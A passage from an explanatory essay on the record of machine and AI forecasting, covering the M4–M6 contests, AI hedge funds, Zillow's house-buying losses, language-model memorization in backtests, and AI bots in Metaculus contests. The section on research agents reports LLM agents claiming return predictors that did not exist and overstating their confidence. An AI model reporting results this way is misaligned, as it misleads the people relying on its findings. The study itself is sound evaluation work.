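| Values to forecast | Hidden from entrants | Hidden from entrants | Did not exist yet |
| Benchmark | Average of three simple methods | Exponential smoothing | Equal chances for every outcome |
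| Best entry's improvement | Almost 10% | 22.4% | About 2% |

### M4: a hybrid wins

The M4 forecasting competition ran from January to May 2018, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six entrants using only machine learning beat the benchmark, and that only one beat a seasonally adjusted random walk.

The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a recurrent neural network with *exponential smoothing*, a method from the 1950s (*M4 Forecast Competition Summary*). Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level and moves it part of the way towards each new value:

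new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

If α is 0.3, the old level is 100 and the latest value is 110, the new level is 103. Smyl used formulas like this to estimate each series' level and seasonal pattern, and used the network to predict the remaining movement. Suppose a shop's sales have a level of 100 a month and are usually 20% below that level in January. If the network predicts 3% growth, the January forecast is 100 × 1.03 × 0.8 = 82.4.

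Smyl trained his networks on many series at once, whereas a network trained on one short series has very little data to learn from. This probably explains much of the difference between his result and those of the pure machine-learning entries. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) provides some support. It reran M4 with simple machine-learning methods, and they came close to the winner on the hourly series, which are much longer than the yearly ones.

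Combining methods also helped. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries combined mostly statistical methods. The runner-up averaged seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, and used a separate machine-learning model to choose the weights.

### M5: boosted trees win on retail sales

Two years later, machine learning clearly won a contest to forecast the sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, described in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020). Entrants also had data on prices, holidays and the days on which shoppers could use food benefits. Including totals for each department, store and state, the contest covered 42,840 series.

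The winner, a South Korean undergraduate named YeonJun Im, built 220 boosted-tree models and averaged six of them for each forecast. Most of the other leading entries whose methods are known also used boosted trees, although the third-place team averaged 43 neural networks. Like Smyl, the leading teams trained their models on many products together.

Even so, only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the best benchmark, and more than half did worse than a forecast that repeated the last value. The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales but only about 3% for individual products, whose sales are much more erratic.

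Many teams also chose the wrong model. For the first three months, a public leaderboard scored each entry's forecast of one 28-day period. Teams then had to commit to a forecast for the next 28 days without feedback. If the organizers had counted each team's best entry instead of the one it chose, 12.2% of teams would have beaten the benchmark. Choosing a model by its recent score is unreliable even for grocery sales, which are far more regular than stock returns.

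Retail sales suit machine learning because they follow weekly and yearly patterns, the store knows its own prices in advance, and shoppers don't change what they buy because someone has forecast it. M5 is therefore good evidence that boosted trees work on this kind of data, but only weak evidence that they can forecast markets.

### M6: forecasting and investing

The next contest, M6, directly tested forecasting in financial markets. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes how teams competed for $300,000 in prizes by submitting forecasts and an imaginary portfolio every four weeks for almost a year, starting in March 2022. Teams made every submission before the market outcomes were known.

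For each of the 100 assets, teams estimated the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the group, from worst to best. To score a forecast, the organizers took the estimated probability of finishing in each fifth or a lower one, subtracted 1 if that happened or 0 if it didn't, and squared the difference. The average of the five squares is the *ranked probability score*, and lower scores are better.

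| Chances from worst to best fifth | Score if asset ends in best fifth | In middle fifth | In worst fifth | Average with no skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The first row is the benchmark. A team without skill could match its forecasting score by giving every outcome a 20% chance, but would do worse with bolder forecasts. The investment benchmark split its money equally among all 100 assets.

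| Result among the 163 teams that entered from the start | Teams | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the forecasting benchmark | 38 | 23.3% |
| Beat the investment benchmark | 47 | 28.8% |
| Beat both | 11 | 6.7% |

If teams' forecasting and investing results were unrelated, 6.7% of teams (23.3% × 28.8%) would have beaten both benchmarks, and 6.7% did. Among teams with original forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and investing scores was only 0.04.

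One likely reason is that a team could forecast well without knowing which assets would rise. A bond fund whose price barely moves will rarely finish in the best or worst fifth of assets. If its true chances of finishing in each fifth, from worst to best, are 5%, 25%, 40%, 25% and 5%, a team that knows them will average a score of 0.103, against 0.116 for the benchmark. That forecast is 11% better, but it gives no reason to buy or short the fund because, as with GARCH, the useful information is about volatility.

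Some of the forecasting skill was probably real. Three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all 12 periods. If each period had been a coin toss, the chance of even one team doing so would have been only 4%.

The evidence for investing skill is much weaker. A few teams earned around 30% while the benchmark earned 0.5%, but the contest was too short to rule out luck. The organizers scored portfolios by dividing total return by the standard deviation of daily returns. About 11% of teams with original portfolios scored above 6.4, equivalent to a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 (ignoring the riskless return). Over one year, about a third of portfolios chosen without skill would do that well if their returns were independent.

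Teams were also overconfident. Even among the 38 that beat the forecasting benchmark, outcomes they considered likely happened less often than they predicted. Averaging all teams' forecasts reduced the overconfidence, and the average beat the benchmark although most teams did not. Machine learning had no clear advantage. Among the top fifth of forecasters, 14 teams used it and 12 used ordinary time-series methods. Among the top fifth of investors, 10 used machine learning and 14 used time-series methods.

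M6 may understate what committed forecasters can do, because many teams lost interest. Only 26 of the 163 teams updated their entries every period, and by the last period 72% of the entries still in the contest were carried over from an earlier period. All five winners of the forecasting prize updated their entries every period.

### The Eurekahedge index

The Eurekahedge AI Hedge Fund Index, an average of funds that use AI or machine learning in their trading, is the most widely quoted source for longer records. Asmundsson's *Machine Learning* (Bloomberg, 2018) reported that the index had gained 7% a year over five years, compared with 13% for the S&P 500. The table adds later figures from Alpha Architect (2024) and The Wall Street Journal's *Some hedge funds thought AI would help them beat the market*.

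| Period | AI index, per year | S&P 500, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five years to 2018 | 7% | 13% |
| January 2011 to January 2020 | 8.9% | 13.4% |
| About 15 years from December 2009 | 9.8% | 13.7% |

The AI funds trailed the stock index by several percentage points a year in each period, so an investor would have made more money in an index fund. This does not show that the AI funds forecast badly. Hedge funds often short some shares or trade currencies and bonds, so they should earn less than stocks in a long boom. Suppose riskless bills paid 1% a year in the first period.

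| If the funds moved, for every 1% move in stocks, by | Expected return | Actual return | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 1% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.4% | 7% | 3.6% |
| 0.8% | 1% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.6% | 7% | −3.6% |

The same 7% can therefore be good or bad, depending on how much market risk the funds took. The study by Chen, Sialm and Xu found that most AI hedge funds trade currencies, bonds, commodities and stock indexes, which NBER calls "diversified macro strategies". The first row is therefore probably closer to the truth.

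Comparing AI funds with other hedge funds is fairer, but the results depend on the years and the database. According to Gravrand (2017), in *Eurekahedge*, AI funds beat the average hedge fund in every year from 2011 to 2016 except 2012. IR Magazine's *AI-led hedge funds struggle for performance* (2019) reported that by 2019 they had lagged their peers for two years. In the first seven months of that year, they gained 2.77%, against 6.36% for hedge funds as a whole. But the data company Preqin, which classified funds differently, found that AI funds had returned 27% over three years, against 24% for all hedge funds (Opalesque).

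Preqin also reported a Sharpe ratio of 1.96 for the AI funds, against 1.40 for all hedge funds. Both ratios are for averages of many funds, and an average is much less volatile than any one fund. If 30 funds each have a volatility of 14% and the correlation between them is 0.02, their average has a volatility of only 3.2%, the figure Preqin reported for AI funds. A Sharpe ratio of 1.96 for the average would then correspond to only about 0.45 for a typical fund, and an investor would have to hold all 30 to earn the higher ratio.

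### Missing funds and backfilled returns

Fund indexes also tend to overstate returns because managers choose whether to report. CFA Institute warns that funds tend to start reporting after doing well and stop after doing badly. Here is an invented example with four new funds.

| | Fund A | Fund B | Fund C | Fund D | True average | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 20% | 10% | −5% | −15% | 2.5% | 15% |
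| Year 2 | 8% | −20% | Closed | Closed | −6% | 8% |

At the end of the first year, funds A and B join the database and submit their past returns, while C and D close without reporting. The index for year 1 now shows 15%, although the average fund earned 2.5%, an error called *backfill bias*. In the second year, B does badly and closes. If the database leaves out B's return, the index shows only A's 8%. Measuring only the funds that last causes this second error, called *survivorship bias*.

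William Fung and David Hsieh estimated in 2000 that survivorship bias added about 3 percentage points a year to the average returns of hedge funds in one database, and that backfill added about 1.4. Both figures depend on how a database treats funds that shut down. Some successful funds also stop reporting because they don't need new investors, and their absence lowers the average. Medallion, which closed to outside money, is an example.

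The Eurekahedge index is small, which makes it especially sensitive to which funds report. Hedge Fund Alpha gave an early count of 23 funds, Asmundsson counted 13 in 2018, and IR Magazine reported about 30 in 2019. One fund entering or leaving an index of 13 can noticeably change its return, and reports from different years may describe different groups of funds.

### An early advantage that faded

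Chen, Sialm and Xu's study is better evidence because it compares AI funds with thousands of other hedge funds and classifies each fund by the description it gave at the time. Before 2017, AI funds earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than the others. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The monthly advantage shrank by about 0.06 percentage points each year, a rate that would eliminate a 0.5-point advantage in a little over eight years.

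The researchers compared the AI funds with other funds run by the same managers to check whether the AI funds belonged to better firms. The AI funds earned about 0.35% a month more, which makes it less likely that good management in general explains the result. But managers choose which of their funds use AI, and may pick those with the best opportunities.

Competition is a plausible reason for the decline. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* finds that returns faded even for early adopters, which suggests that the methods became less profitable, not just that weaker managers adopted them later. Backfill could also explain some of the decline, because if AI funds were newer than other funds in the early years, backfilled returns would make up more of their record and exaggerate their lead. Some of that early lead could also have been luck, since there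 were few AI funds before 2017.

The decline may also not apply to newer tools. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned annual abnormal returns 2 to 4 percentage points higher than those that did not. In China, quantitative funds beat human stock pickers by more than 20 percentage points in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026). But Chinese quantitative funds also suffered some of the heavy 2026 losses described earlier.

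### AIEQ, Sentient and Numerai

Three products attracted attention because their sellers put AI at the center of the investment process. One was AIEQ, an exchange-traded fund launched by the start-up EquBot in October 2017. It used IBM's Watson software to pick US stocks by analyzing news, company reports and other data. From the fund's launch to the end of 2024, the S&P 500 returned about 160%, including dividends, and AIEQ returned roughly half as much. In 2022, AIEQ lost around 30%, while the index lost 18%.

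CFA Institute suggests that AI exchange-traded funds may do poorly because they can only buy stocks, whereas hedge funds can also short them and trade other assets. This restriction could explain why the exchange-traded funds trail AI hedge funds, but not why one of them, AIEQ, trailed the S&P 500, which also contains only stocks.

At least one AI stock fund did well. Asmundsson describes BUZZ, which chose stocks with a neural network trained to judge what people wrote about them online. It returned an average of 21% a year from 2016 to October 2018. But it managed only $11 million, and two and a half years of returns in a rising market are weak evidence of skill.

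Sentient Technologies, a San Francisco company that had raised more than $140 million, evolved trading rules with a method much like the genetic programming of the 1990s. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Sentient was closing its hedge fund, which had gained about 4% in 2017 and was roughly flat in 2018. The fund did not run long enough to show whether the rules had any value, but even with enormous computing power, Sentient had not earned returns good enough to keep investors.

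Numerai, founded in San Francisco in 2015, gets its forecasts from outsiders. It gives data scientists encrypted stock-market data so that they can't tell which companies they are forecasting or trade on the results themselves. They submit rankings of stocks and can bet Numerai's cryptocurrency on them. Numerai pays them more of the currency if a ranking proves accurate and destroys part of their stake if it doesn't.

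Numerai's fund trades on an average of the rankings, weighted by stake. If one person stakes 900 coins and scores a stock 0.8, and another stakes 100 coins and scores it 0.3, the combined score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Staking discourages overfitting because an entrant who chooses the model with the luckiest of 1,000 backtests will probably lose money. It also creates a long series of forecasts made before the outcomes are known, although Numerai still has to turn them into profitable trades.

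Numerai's fund lost about 17% in 2023 and gained about 25% in 2024, for a total return of about 4% over the two years, compared with about 10% for Treasury bills. The company reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.75 for 2024, but that figure excludes the 2023 loss, and a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of at least 1. In 2025 JPMorgan agreed to invest up to $500 million, presumably after seeing more detailed records than the public has.

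### Zillow's houses

The most expensive public failure of a price model in these years was at Zillow, a US property website. Zillow had published automatic estimates of home values, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, made minor repairs and resold them. To make an offer, Zillow had to forecast what a house would sell for several months later, after repairs and selling costs. Its pricing combined models with human review, but in early 2021 it began using the Zestimate as the opening offer on some houses.

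For houses that were not on the market, the Zestimate's median error was about 7%. On a $400,000 house, that is $28,000, more than the profit a company like Zillow can expect on a typical sale. Sellers can compare the offer with others, and they know about problems missing from the model's data, such as a noisy neighbor or a damp basement. They are therefore more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the errors don't cancel out across thousands of houses as they mostly would if sellers accepted offers at random.

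Suppose 300 houses are each worth $400,000, and the model's errors are zero on average.

| Zillow's offer | Houses | Owners who accept | Gain or loss on each house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $380,000 | 100 | 5 | $20,000 |
| $400,000 | 100 | 20 | $0 |
| $420,000 | 100 | 50 | −$20,000 |

Zillow buys 75 houses and loses an average of $12,000, or 3%, on each because of *adverse selection*, even though the model is right on average. Zillow could lower every offer to allow for this, but then fewer owners would accept and some would sell to a competitor.

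The problem gets worse when the whole market changes direction. If price growth slows and the model's estimates lag, all the offers become too high at once and more owners accept. Zillow bought 3,805 houses in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, but sold only 3,032 in the third. A shortage of workers delayed repairs, so the company held more houses for longer.

In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its business of buying and selling houses and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The division lost $881 million before tax in 2021, a figure that also includes salaries, interest and other costs.

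Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, but managers' decisions also contributed. Earlier in 2021, prices had risen faster than Zillow's models predicted, so its offers were too low and it bought fewer houses than planned. According to The Wall Street Journal, managers responded by raising offers and pushing to buy more houses, just before price growth slowed. Shareholders later sued, alleging that Zillow had hidden these increases from them.

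Outsiders cannot determine precisely how much of the loss came from the models' forecasts, because Zillow has not published those forecasts alongside its offers. But growing so quickly clearly made the loss larger. The $304 million comes to about $31,000 for each house Zillow held. If Zillow had bought only as many houses in the third quarter as in the second, the same loss per house would have totaled roughly $120 million.

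Its larger rival Opendoor bought more than 15,000 houses in the same quarter and still made a gross profit on the ones it sold, so the market alone did not make losses inevitable. But Opendoor had trouble with forecasting too. It lost $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and house prices fell in many cities.

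## 2023 to 2026: language-model forecasters compared with the earlier record

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers began asking it to forecast share prices. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, and can then judge whether a headline is good news for a company without being trained on returns. This avoids one of the field's oldest problems, the overfitting that occurred when White trained his network on IBM's returns. But the text the model learned from often describes what happened after the headlines it is tested on.

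### Remembering the answer

If a researcher asks a language model trained on text up to 2023 to pretend it is January 2020 and forecast US stocks for March, an accurate forecast may just reproduce information from the training text, which included thousands of articles about the pandemic crash. In the earnings study corrected in 2025, future information entered through misdated data. Here, the model contains future information even if every fact in the question is correctly dated.

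In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much GPT-4o, an OpenAI model trained on data up to October 2023, had memorized. They gave it the name of a series and a date and asked for the value.

| Task | Before the training cutoff | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Direction of the S&P 500's daily change, share correct | 81% | 46% |
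| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Month and year of a set of *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines, share correct | 90% | 21% |

A trader who correctly predicted the market's direction on 81% of days would have an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 12 before costs, three or four times Medallion's. A backtest of GPT-4o on those years could therefore look better than any real fund's record even if the model had no forecasting skill.

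When the researchers also supplied the previous two days' closing levels, the average error was 0.5% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The small error after the cutoff is weak evidence of skill on new data, because each day's closing level is close to the previous day's. The share of days with a correctly predicted direction fell from 81% to 54%, which is probably no better than guessing "up" every day in a rising market.

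One of two ways researchers have tried to block these memories is to tell the model to ignore anything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For the few quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

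The other method is to mask names, numbers, places and dates to keep the model from recognizing the company or period. In one masked transcript, a chief executive mentioned production delays, a large order and a network of design centers. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It also recognized every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Even if the model had failed to name a company, that would not have proved that masking worked, because it might still have recognized the industry or the year.

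Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that no instruction can reveal what a model would have forecast without what it has memorized. A model may forecast accurately through skill or because it recalls the outcome, and an inaccurate forecast may be an imitation of what people wrote at the time. The problem extends to any task that calls for judgment. For example, a model may rate the tone of a 2007 article about housing as negative because of what happened in 2008. It can still safely extract the names in the article.

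The proof does not show how large the error is in practice, but one comparison suggests it can be large. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them mostly inaccurate and out of date, whereas its backdated forecasts had been about as good as those from established methods.

### Testing after the training data end

The simplest remedy is to test a model only on events after its training data end. Lopez-Lira and Tang did this in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), using a version of GPT-4 trained on text up to September 2021. They gave it headlines from October 2021 to May 2024 about 4,123 US companies and asked whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price.

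A portfolio based on the model's answers moved in the predicted direction on about 90% of days, but most of that move came before anyone could trade on the headline. Prices then kept moving in the same direction for a day or two. Buying the stocks with good news and shorting those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs, with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.97. The ratio was 1.66 using GPT-3.5, an older model, and the strategy lost money with most of the smallest models.

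Replacing every position daily takes four trades, so the strategy breaks even at a cost of 0.085% per trade. It earns 0.14% a day after costs if each trade costs 0.05%, and loses 0.06% a day if each costs 0.1%. The drift was also strongest in small companies, whose shares cost more to trade. Lopez-Lira and Tang concluded that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit it.

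The strategy also became less profitable over time.

| Period | Yearly Sharpe ratio before costs |
| --- | --- |
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices began to absorb news faster as more investors used language models. This is plausible for 2023 and 2024, but the largest fall in the Sharpe ratio came earlier, when almost nobody had ChatGPT. Trading firms already had other programs that read the news, and luck may have inflated the first Sharpe ratio, which was measured over three months and so has a standard error of about 2. The decline of published stock predictors was hard to explain for similar reasons.

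Testing after the cutoff also means that every new model starts with almost no test data. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) use each older model's cutoff as a starting date. They find that the information these models extracted from pre-cutoff text is associated with companies' later results and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures capture. But each model provides only one starting date, so such evidence builds up slowly.

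### Models trained only on earlier text

A more expensive remedy is to train a separate model for each year. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) built one model for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only text available by the end of that year. They used the 2013 model to process business news from 2014, the 2014 model for news from 2015, and so on until May 2020.

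They used these models' internal representation of each article, a list of numbers called an *embedding*, rather than asking the models for opinions. Embeddings in the larger models had 4,096 entries. They averaged each company's embeddings over a month and removed whatever known stock characteristics could explain. They then ranked the stocks by each entry to form 4,096 portfolios, each holding more of the stocks with high values and shorting those with low ones. A ridge regression combined these portfolios into one.

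The combined portfolios had annualized Sharpe ratios of about 1.0 to 1.5, compared with 0.7 for an earlier, smaller model with a training cutoff date. Versions trained on text from the whole period did about as well, so memory of later events seems to have added little. But a Sharpe ratio measured over about six years has a standard error of about 0.4, which could hide a moderate effect. The returns also exclude trading costs.

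*DatedGPT* (2026) measures the effect of memory more directly. Each year's model scored the next year's headlines, and then the latest model scored the headlines from every year.

| Model | Sharpe ratio, earlier text only | Sharpe ratio, latest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIT-4B, from Kelly and colleagues | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| The same, trained to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 3.20 | 3.65 |

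Memory raised the Sharpe ratio by 4% for one model and 70% for another. The instruction-trained model that did worst here had produced the best portfolios in the embedding test, so the results depend heavily on how researchers turn text into a signal.

These models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones and have probably memorized far less. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 58% on seven tests of common-sense reasoning, while a Google model of similar size trained on text with no date limit averaged 69%. Nobody has published a version of a leading 2026 model trained only on text from before a set date, so backtests of these models still can't separate forecasting skill from memory of what happened.

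### Agents that search for predictors

Language models can also do research. An *agent*, a model that can run programs and act on the results, can test dozens of predictors in minutes, which makes data snooping easier. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often agents report a discovery when there is none.

Liu simulated the data, so the right answer was known and the agents had no real returns to remember. Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight possible predictors. It could make up to 40 calls to run code and try models, then had to state whether its model would beat the historical average. A separate program checked the model on 360 later months. In 110 samples none of the eight predictors worked, and in others one did.

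For comparison, Liu ran a standard regression test on each of the eight predictors and on the average return over the past year. To correct for running nine tests, Liu required the best result to be significant at the 5% ÷ 9 level, or about 0.56%.

| | Claimed success with no real predictor | Claimed success with a real predictor (R² of 1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
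| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B (a smaller open model) | 35% | 44% |
| Corrected regression test | 8% | 56% |

Testing eight useless, independent predictors at the usual 5% level gives a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that at least one will look significant. Three of the four agents made false claims at least that often, as if they had tested many predictors without correcting for the number of tests.

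Opus and Terra found more of the real predictors than the test did, partly because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it produced as many false claims as each agent, none of the three commercial agents had a clear advantage over it. Qwen found far fewer real predictors than the loosened test.

Liu then added one sentence to the commercial agents' instructions, telling them to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried.

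| | False claims, before → after | Real predictors found, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

(Liu ran Sol and Terra again for this comparison, so their starting figures differ slightly from those above.)

Whether the sentence is worth adding depends on how rare real predictors are. Suppose a fund gives an agent 1,000 data sets, 100 of which contain a real predictor.

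| | Real predictors reported | False reports | Share of reports that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus, original instructions | 74 | 306 | 19% |
| Opus, with the sentence | 45 | 27 | 63% |
| Terra, original instructions | 71 | 369 | 16% |
| Terra, with the sentence | 15 | 9 | 63% |
| Corrected regression test | 56 | 72 | 44% |

Opus's reports become much more reliable while finding moderately fewer real predictors, but Terra misses most of the predictors it could have found. Opus found 45% of the real predictors, slightly more than the 39% found by a regression test with about the same rate of false claims. A regression test with a 1% rate of false claims found 25%, well above Terra's 15% and Sol's 6%, so Terra and Sol had become more cautious than the instruction required.

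The agents' conclusions also depended on what Liu told them to expect. In a separate experiment, one version of the instructions mentioned earlier research that had found a real signal, and another warned that the search was very unlikely to work. On identical data, Opus claimed success in 61% of samples with the first version and 32% with the second, while Terra did so in 87% and 34%.

The three commercial agents were overconfident too. When they claimed success, they gave their models an average chance of 59% to 69% of beating the historical average, but the models did so only 35% to 48% of the time. (Even a real predictor this weak can lose to the average over 360 months.)

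In that experiment, Liu built the returns by reshuffling pieces of real data, and some of the agents' models forecast well by recognizing repeated sequences. Such repeats would not occur in a real market. They also appeared in the later months that were meant to catch overfitting.

The simulations may underrate the agents. They never contained more than one simple predictor, which is what the regression test looks for, so they didn't test an agent's ability to find complicated patterns. Liu also didn't test human analysts, who might make as many false claims. One safeguard is to let the agent search but have someone else apply a fixed test to data withheld from the agent. In Liu's samples, this kept false claims to 5% or less but detected only 25% to 28% of the real predictors.

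### Stock picks made in advance

A few researchers have recorded chatbots' stock picks before the outcomes occurred, as Cowles did with the financial services of 1928. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected recommendations from several models every day. They began in August 2025 and covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to a summary of the study.

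The models mostly picked large, successful technology companies and left out many sectors. Media attention seemed to drive their choices. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) reports that the chosen companies received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company. ChatGPT's portfolio became even more concentrated as it traded.

The portfolios beat the S&P 500 but earned no statistically significant abnormal return. Carlin and colleagues measured abnormal return by comparing each stock with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance. If a chosen stock gained 30% and similar stocks gained 28%, its abnormal return was 2 percentage points. Most of the portfolios' lead over the S&P 500 therefore came from owning the kinds of stock that had done well that year.

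But the test was too short to rule out skill. If the abnormal returns had a volatility of 10% a year, an advantage would have to exceed about 23% a year to be statistically significant over nine months.

Another paper, *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), reached a more favourable conclusion, that an AI agent's assessments do predict stock returns.

### Models pretrained on other series

Google's TimesFM, which did well at forecasting volatility, is one of a family of models that apply language-model methods to numbers. Another, Chronos, sorts possible values into numbered bins and predicts the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. Developers train these models on time series from many fields, so they can forecast a new series without further training.

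*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) compared six pretrained models with five neural networks trained separately on each stock. The models forecast daily returns for Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan and Meta up to 20 trading days ahead. The paper calculated each stock's returns in two ways, which made ten tasks, and the pretrained models performed better on eight.

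Beating other networks was easier than beating the random walk, which here means forecasting a return of zero every day. For Apple, JPMorgan and Meta, even the best model had larger errors than the random walk. Only two improvements over the random walk were statistically significant, one for Amazon and one for Google. Testing 11 models on five stocks allows 55 comparisons, and two or three could appear significant by chance.

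The size of the gains is also in doubt, because the paper's text reports improvements of around 0.1% while its tables show 9% for Amazon and 23% for Google. If returns followed a bell curve, cutting the average error by 23% would mean an R² of about 40%, many times higher than is credible for daily returns. By the standard that Campbell and Thompson set for regressions, a result this large more likely reflects an error or chance in the sample than real predictability.

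The same paper describes a 2025 study of stocks around the world by Eghbal Rahimikia and colleagues. Pretrained models used as supplied did worse than standard machine-learning methods, but similar models trained from scratch on financial data closed much of the gap. As with the dated language models, the choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as the model's design.

### Forecasting contests

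AI has improved much faster at forecasting news events. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people and AI systems estimate the chances of events such as an election victory or a military strike. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a bot Metaculus built from a Google model with a news search came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In spring 2026, a system from the start-up Preseen came third, behind two people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

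No AI had won the Cup before the summer 2026 contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that a bot led the contest on August 20, with people second and third and bots fourth and fifth. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September.

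The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Metaculus also runs a longer comparison, FutureEval, and reports that its spring 2026 round had 297 scored questions and 173 bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters.

| Round | Bots' average score relative to professionals |
| --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
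| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals'. If the bots give an event an 80% chance, the professionals give it 70% and it occurs, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.7) = 13.4. A deficit of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did, while a deficit of 0.3 points means that the two were nearly identical.

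The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team's true lead could be as much as 6 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the tie depends on using the best bots.

ForecastBench, another comparison, gives a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how those people would have done on later questions. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to FutureEval, where professionals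 and bots competed in the same season.

These results are relevant to a prediction that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that chance causes much of the error in such forecasts and that skilled people are already close to the best possible accuracy.

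The prediction has held so far, because bots have only tied with a team of professionals, and winning one Cup against individuals is not a meaningful lead over trained teams. But it looks much less likely to keep holding than it did in mid-2025, when the professionals were 20 points ahead.

### Does the financial record apply?

The history of financial forecasting seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor. Forecasters have gained more data and better methods over ninety years, yet their monthly return forecasts still explain about 1% of the variation or less. In Timmermann and Vulicevic's tests, larger neural networks eventually stopped doing better. If most of the future is noise, greater capability soon stops improving forecasts.

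The main objection is that share prices adjust to forecasts, but most events don't. Suppose public information justifies an 80% chance that a parliament will pass a bill, and a good human forecaster gives 65%. A model that gives 80% will outscore the human by an average of 5.4 points per question on the FutureEval scale. Its advantage will be just as large if a thousand other models give the same forecast, because their forecasts don't change the vote.

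Suppose traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if the bill passes. If the contract costs 65 cents, the model's 80% forecast is worth an average of 15 cents per contract. Other traders with the same forecast will buy until the price reaches 80 cents, and then the forecast is worth nothing. Forecasting can therefore improve a lot without raising the average forecaster's profits.

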